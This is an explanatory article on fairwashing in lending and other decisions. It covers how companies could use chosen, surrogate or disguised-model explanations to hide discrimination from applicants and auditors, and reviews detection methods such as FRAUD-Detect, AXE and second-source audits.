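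This variety exists even when nobody is looking for a fair-looking model. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) studied copies that a rival might make by querying a company's model and training on the answers. They generated thousands of slight variants of each copy. On a census task of predicting income, even in the settings where fidelity was highest, some variant disagreed with the original copy on 8% to 10% of people. The variants also differed in their fairness scores, which compared white and black people. These copies are neural networks that nobody can read, so they aren't explanations, but someone choosing among them has the same freedom.

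### Choosing among true explanations

A company may not need an inaccurate explanation to make an unfair model look fair, because the same refusal usually has several true what-if explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. His model would have accepted her with a higher income and two more years of work, or if she had been a man. Bob truthfully tells her about the income and work but doesn't mention her sex.

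Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so he broke his own rule. But a lender can also choose the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job could get a loan in either of these ways, among others:

- She earns €3,000 more and is a man.
- She earns €1,000 more, has a permanent job and is a year older.

The first explanation ranks higher when they are compared by number of changes, but the second ranks slightly higher on a standard measure of distance between the real and the imagined applicant. A lender that reports using the distance measure can leave gender out of its explanation and still appear to follow a respectable procedure.

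The choice of software gives a lender still more freedom. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared the explanations several what-if algorithms gave for one refused credit applicant. These differed so widely that a lender could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. One program, DiCE, lets users choose which features may appear, so a lender can keep gender out of every explanation. LIME generates its altered copies at random, so a lender could also run it repeatedly and keep the explanation it preferred.

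### Models that treat artificial cases differently

An auditor can avoid this kind of selection by running the explanation method herself. Her explanation still depends on the altered copies, some of which describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The model's outputs for these cases affect the explanation, even though they may have nothing to do with how the model treats real people.

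Slack and colleagues built disguised models that decided by race alone or by gender alone when a case looked real, and by an innocuous feature when it looked artificial. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, LIME's explanation of the openly discriminatory model gave race a score of −0.42 and every other feature zero. Its explanation of the disguised version gave race a score of 0 and an irrelevant decoy feature a score of 0.42.

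They then counted how often the disguise removed race or gender from first place in the explanation:

| Data | Model decides by | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | – |

The Communities and Crime dataset covers 1,994 US communities, and the models predict whether a community has a high rate of violent crime. The German Credit dataset covers 1,000 loan applicants. Slack and colleagues tested on a tenth of each dataset, so the German Credit percentages are based on about 100 people.

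SHAP was harder to fool because its scores must add up to a fixed total. When no single feature accounts for that total, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several, and race can be one of them. In one published example, race's contribution shrinks greatly in the SHAP explanation but doesn't disappear.

Fooling SHAP also made the models discriminate less reliably. The models disguised against LIME treated every real case in the test exactly as the openly discriminatory model did. Those disguised against SHAP did so in only 91% of cases on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime, because they misclassified some real cases as artificial and so did not discriminate. A disguise designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so the model's owner would have to guess which method the auditor would use.

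### Would it work outside the laboratory?

An auditor could have exposed these models immediately, without LIME, by counting their decisions by race. The one for COMPAS labelled every black defendant, and no one else, high risk.

Regulators make such comparisons. In *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reports that its examiners analysed outcomes at credit-card lenders that used complex scoring models and found disproportionately negative results for black and Hispanic applicants. In the experiments where surrogates made the black box look fair, the same kind of analysis would reveal the gap between groups in its decisions.

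A refused applicant can't do this, because she knows only her own decision. A count also shows the size of a gap but not its cause. A lender with a gap of 10 points might attribute it entirely to differences in income and debt, and produce an explanation to support this. A misleading explanation would be most useful to the lender in this situation, but Slack and colleagues didn't test it, since their models had the largest gap possible. Those models are a fair test of LIME and SHAP, which ought to find race when nothing else affects the decision, but they are a poor guide to how much discrimination a company could hide.

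Nobody designed the black boxes with flattering surrogates to discriminate, and their gaps may partly reflect real differences in the data, such as the larger share of men with high incomes in 1994. Calling these models "unfair" is therefore questionable, but the surrogates still understated the gaps. All these experiments used public benchmark datasets, most of them small by a lender's standards. They show what an owner willing to deceive could do, but they don't measure how many companies would try it.

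There appears to be no publicly documented case of a company deliberately fairwashing a machine-learning model. The banks and hospitals that manipulate explanations in the paper by Goethals and colleagues are hypothetical. In the nearest real case, the US student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025, according to a press release from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

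The settlement document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that until September 2017 Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the average default rate at the applicant's school or college. This allegedly made the model more likely to penalise black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. When Earnest's staff refused someone manually, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. If the true reason was missing, they allegedly picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that failed, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, but could not see how the model had reached its decision.

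The result resembles fairwashing, since some applicants could have received an innocuous reason instead of one that disadvantaged black and Hispanic borrowers. But the Attorney General alleged only that Earnest knew or should have known that its practices were unfair or deceptive, not that it designed the menu to hide discrimination. Earnest denies the allegations. The refinancing model was a scorecard with weights that people had chosen, so it was a black box to applicants only because they couldn't see it. If the allegations are right, Earnest produced the wrong reasons without a surrogate or a disguised model.

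The CFPB also criticised car-loan companies for not checking that their procedures for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Some of these companies' scoring models used more than a thousand variables. The bureau allows lenders to use post-hoc methods to find the reasons, but requires them to be able to validate those methods.

Neither case proves that a lender gave inaccurate reasons, let alone that it chose them to hide discrimination. But the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that companies don't fairwash their models, because a successful attempt would satisfy both the customer and the auditor. An investigator would need access to the model's real decisions as well as the explanation to discover it.

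## Can people or auditors recognise a misleading explanation?

People who receive an explanation usually have nothing to check it against, and experiments suggest that they often take it on trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) were the first to demonstrate this, in *How do I fool you?*. They developed a way to generate explanations that closely match a black box's outputs but misrepresent its biases. Their study found that such explanations could lead experts in the relevant field to trust a problematic model.

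An explanation can have this effect even if everything in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every black man will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. They divided 83 people into three groups and showed each person eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and a note about who had developed the model. Another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third, the "everything" group, saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the exam results of three similar candidates.

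All these details were correct, but none of them revealed the rule. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been 94.8% accurate, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds. The panel on similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted that every black man would fail.

People in the "everything" group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule, and only three people got part of it. The extra information also made people rate the model as fairer on race, but it didn't significantly change their ratings of gender bias,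 general bias or ethics. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Explanations may also discourage people from challenging a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, 2026) reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when people learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

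The press release presents this as good news for courts, but does not mention whether the explanations were accurate. The participants couldn't have checked, so a false explanation that was equally clear and respectful might have worked just as well. If so, some people with good grounds for an appeal would decide not to appeal.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports user studies of five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, applied to biased models. The better people understood a model, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted it. But the researchers could raise trust by redesigning the display so that people perceived less bias, even when they still understood the model well. If a bank kept whichever explanation its customers trusted most, as Lipton feared, it would therefore tend to keep one that hid the bias.

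### Telling a dishonest surrogate from a poor one

An auditor who has the black box's decisions can compare them with the surrogate's. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows that even an honest surrogate tends to understate the black box's parity gap, because it makes mistakes. A smaller gap in the surrogate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of deceit.

Suppose a surrogate approves a share $T$ of the people the black box approved and a share $F$ of the people it refused. These are the surrogate's true-positive and false-positive rates, measured against the black box. Suppose also that both rates are the same for men and women. If the black box approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

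$$Tp+F(1-p)=F+(T-F)\,p$$

Subtracting the women's rate from the men's removes the $F$ that stands alone, so the surrogate's gap is $T-F$ times the black box's gap. The surrogate therefore understates the gap by

$$\text{gap}\times(1+F-T)$$

If the black box's gap is 0.20, $T$ is 0.95 and $F$ is 0.03, the surrogate understates the gap by 0.20 × (1 − 0.95 + 0.03) = 0.016. It shows a gap of 18.4 percentage points instead of 20, even though nobody tried to make the model look fairer. Mistakes made at the same rates in both groups make the groups look more alike, and only a surrogate that copies the black box perfectly avoids this.

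Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing if the black box is unfair. This is true only in a loose sense, because they count accidental understatement of the gap between groups as fairwashing and assume that the surrogate does not overstate that gap. A surrogate can overstate it if its mistakes mostly favour the group that the black box already treats better.

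Their method for detecting deliberate fairwashing, FRAUD-Detect, compares $T$ and $F$ between the groups. In the earlier example, the surrogate refused 5 of the 50 men whom the black box had approved and approved 8 of the 70 women whom it had refused, which gives these rates:

| | Black box's approvals kept ($T$) | Black box's refusals reversed ($F$) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 0% |
| Women | 100% | 11% |

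If the surrogate had made mistakes at the men's rates in both groups, it would have understated the gap by 2 points, and at the women's rates, by 2.3 points. It understated the gap by 13 points, so most of the understatement comes from the fact that its error rates differed between men and women.

The surrogate's overall fidelity of 93.5% doesn't reveal this, which fits Aïvodji and colleagues' 2021 finding that an auditor can't identify fair-looking surrogates by their fidelity. Breaking down the same errors by group can expose these surrogates.

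FRAUD-Detect reduces the comparison to a single score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} m_k\ln\frac{m_k}{w_k}$$

$m$ stands for the four rates $T$, $F$, $1-F$ and $1-T$ for men, and $w$ for the same rates for women. The score is zero if the surrogate makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, and an auditor suspects fairwashing if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example above, the score is infinite because the surrogate refuses some of the approved men but none of the approved women. An auditor would have to replace the zeros with small numbers to get a finite score.

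Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing, using four kinds of black box, with logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. The score rose as they reduced the surrogate's gap. For example, when they halved the gap of decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, the score quadrupled. The scores of honest and fairwashed surrogates could differ by more than 0.6. But the size of the rise varied with the dataset and the black box, so an auditor can't rely on one threshold in every case.

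Shamsabadi and colleagues also looked for surrogates that could evade the test. One black-box model for COMPAS had a parity gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that escaped detection had a gap of 0.107. They present gaps above 10% as evidence that a company can't evade the test and still fairwash its model. This is too optimistic, since that surrogate showed only half the model's true gap. With the threshold at 0.2, a surrogate with no gap escaped detection.

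A stricter threshold would flag more surrogates built to deceive, but it would also flag more built in good faith. Balagopalan and colleagues found that fidelity can differ between groups even when nobody is trying to deceive.

FRAUD-Detect requires no access to the black box. The auditor needs the decisions that people in the suing group received, their sex or race, and the surrogate's outputs for the same people. She could find a gap in approvals between groups from the decisions and group labels alone, but the test helps her judge whether the explanation was built to conceal that gap. A high score does not prove intent, because someone could have chosen a flattering surrogate without meaning to mislead.

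### Exposing disguised models

Slack and colleagues' disguised models pose a different problem because they behave harmlessly on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) try to weaken the disguise by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

Chauhan and colleagues expected combining LIME and SHAP to help because the two methods fail differently. A disguise works only if it can distinguish artificial cases from real ones, and they score this ability on a scale where 1 is perfect. On COMPAS, LIME resisted the disguise until the score reached about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually. The combined method's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the disguise's score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

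This is a modest improvement, and it helps least against the most effective disguises. If LIME gives race a score of zero, as it did for the disguised COMPAS model that Slack and colleagues published, the product of the LIME and SHAP scores is zero, however high the SHAP score is. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a disguise designed to defeat it. Like LIME and SHAP, their method requires permission to run the model on altered cases.

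An auditor can avoid artificial cases by using AXE, a measure that Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. AXE scores an explanation by how well the features it identifies as important predict the model's outputs for real people. Suppose an explanation ranks race as the most important feature in a defendant's score. Using race alone, the auditor finds the other defendants most similar to him and checks whether the model's usual output for them matches its output for him. She repeats this for every defendant, and the explanation's AXE score is the share of matches.

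Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on ten disguised models built with Slack and colleagues' method. The true explanation scored higher than the decoys for all ten. For one COMPAS model, explanations that named race scored 0.99 and those that named the decoy scored 0.74. Two older measures, which alter features and observe how much the output changes, failed on three and seven of the ten models, respectively. Like LIME and SHAP, they query the model on artificial cases, so the disguise works on them too.

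These cases were easy in one respect, because each model decided by race or gender alone. AXE also rewards features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. In a group where postal district and low income coincided exactly, the false explanation "your income was too low" would score about as well as the true one for the black box that used only district. AXE can therefore detect a false explanation that cites a feature with little relation to the decisions, but not one that cites a plausible feature closely correlated with the real reason.

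An auditor using AXE needs a set of real cases, the model's outputs for them and the explanations. She doesn't need to query the model on new cases. If she wants to test whether the model relies on race or gender, the data must include them.

### Checking for cherry-picked explanations

Neither method helps when a company chooses among true explanations. Hinns and colleagues studied how often an auditor could catch a lender who generates several what-if explanations and never shows one that mentions sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor's success depended heavily on what the lender disclosed.

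In the most favourable case, the auditor has the model, the code, the random settings and the lender's stated rule for choosing an explanation. She can generate the alternative explanations and check whether the lender followed the rule. This worked on the Adult Income dataset when the lender claimed to choose the explanation closest to the applicant's real data, because the auditor found closer ones that he had left out. When he claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked consistent with the rule. The auditor had to check 100 cases to find 8 in which he had passed over a better explanation. She would find nothing if the lender picked a rule afterwards that justified his choices.

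If the lender withholds some of the settings, the auditor has to allow for random variation. Hinns and colleagues ran the explanation program with many random settings, both with all features allowed and with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted program needed fewer changes per explanation on average, although a suspicious auditor might expect it to need more. This can happen because the program stops at the first explanation that works, and excluding some features can lead it to a shorter one by chance. An auditor who saw only the averages could not have distinguished a lender that excluded sensitive features from an honest one whose random settings happened to produce similar results.

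An auditor who sees only the explanations will find it practically impossible to detect whether the lender selected them, unless the auditor knows a good deal about the kind of model the lender uses. Refused applicants who pooled their letters would be in the same position. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure before anyone has seen the results, instead of trying to detect selection afterwards. This would remove most of the lender's freedom, although someone would still have to choose the procedure, and a lender could lobby for a convenient one.

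### When the auditor sees a different model

All this assumes the auditor receives the model's real decisions. When she investigates a complaint, she can get them from the complainants. In a routine audit, she may have to send queries through an interface the company runs, and the company could connect it to a fairer model than the one it uses on customers.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with no other information source cannot detect the substitution if the substitute model passes the fairness test. They propose comparing the interface's answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see on its website. In 2024, researchers making a similar comparison found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public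 one, though such discrepancies can have innocent causes.

The two sources rarely match exactly. A hiring website, for instance, may show an applicant's first name but not their sex, so the auditor has to guess it from the name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a rule based on the name's last letter, which is right for 94.2% of French names. Some mismatches will therefore appear even if the company is honest, and the auditor flags a problem only when there are too many for chance to explain.

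One simulation used the Adult Income dataset and a model that gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men. US hiring guidelines use 80% as a rule of thumb for the minimum acceptable ratio. The simulated company met this threshold by changing 32% of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones on the audit interface. The auditor made 750 queries. She detected the manipulation 70% of the time when she checked 127 of them against a second source, and every time when she checked about 340.

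The 70% is hard to reconcile with the formula in the same paper, which implies about 7 mismatches in 127 checks for an honest company and about 43 for this one. An auditor could hardly miss that difference. The exact number of checks is therefore uncertain, but the case for a second source doesn't depend on it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also require that the company not supply the figures used to estimate how often the matching rule fails, because it could exaggerate the failure rate until its own manipulation looked like ordinary error.

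A company could also be honest during the audit and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the people the auditor checked. They prove that the company can always widen the parity gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

where $B$ is the number of people the auditor checks and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely those it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other.

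In the approval example, the black box refused 50 men and approved 30 women, so $N$ is 80. If an auditor checks 40 people, even the best possible choice leaves 40 decisions that the company can reverse. Each reversal widens the gap by one point, so the gap could grow from 20 points to 60. She would have to check all 80 people to rule out any widening. If her sample must also roughly reflect the original gap, she has to use some of her checks on people outside the 80, and the company can usually widen the gap further.

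These figures apply to a company that wants as much discrimination as possible and can change any individual decision. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula predicts, and it grew less still when the auditor checked more people. A real lender would also lose money by refusing good customers just to widen a gap. The formula applies to a single audit based only on decisions, and the company has to know which people the auditor checked. A later audit of different people, or a new group of complainants with the decisions they received, could expose the change.
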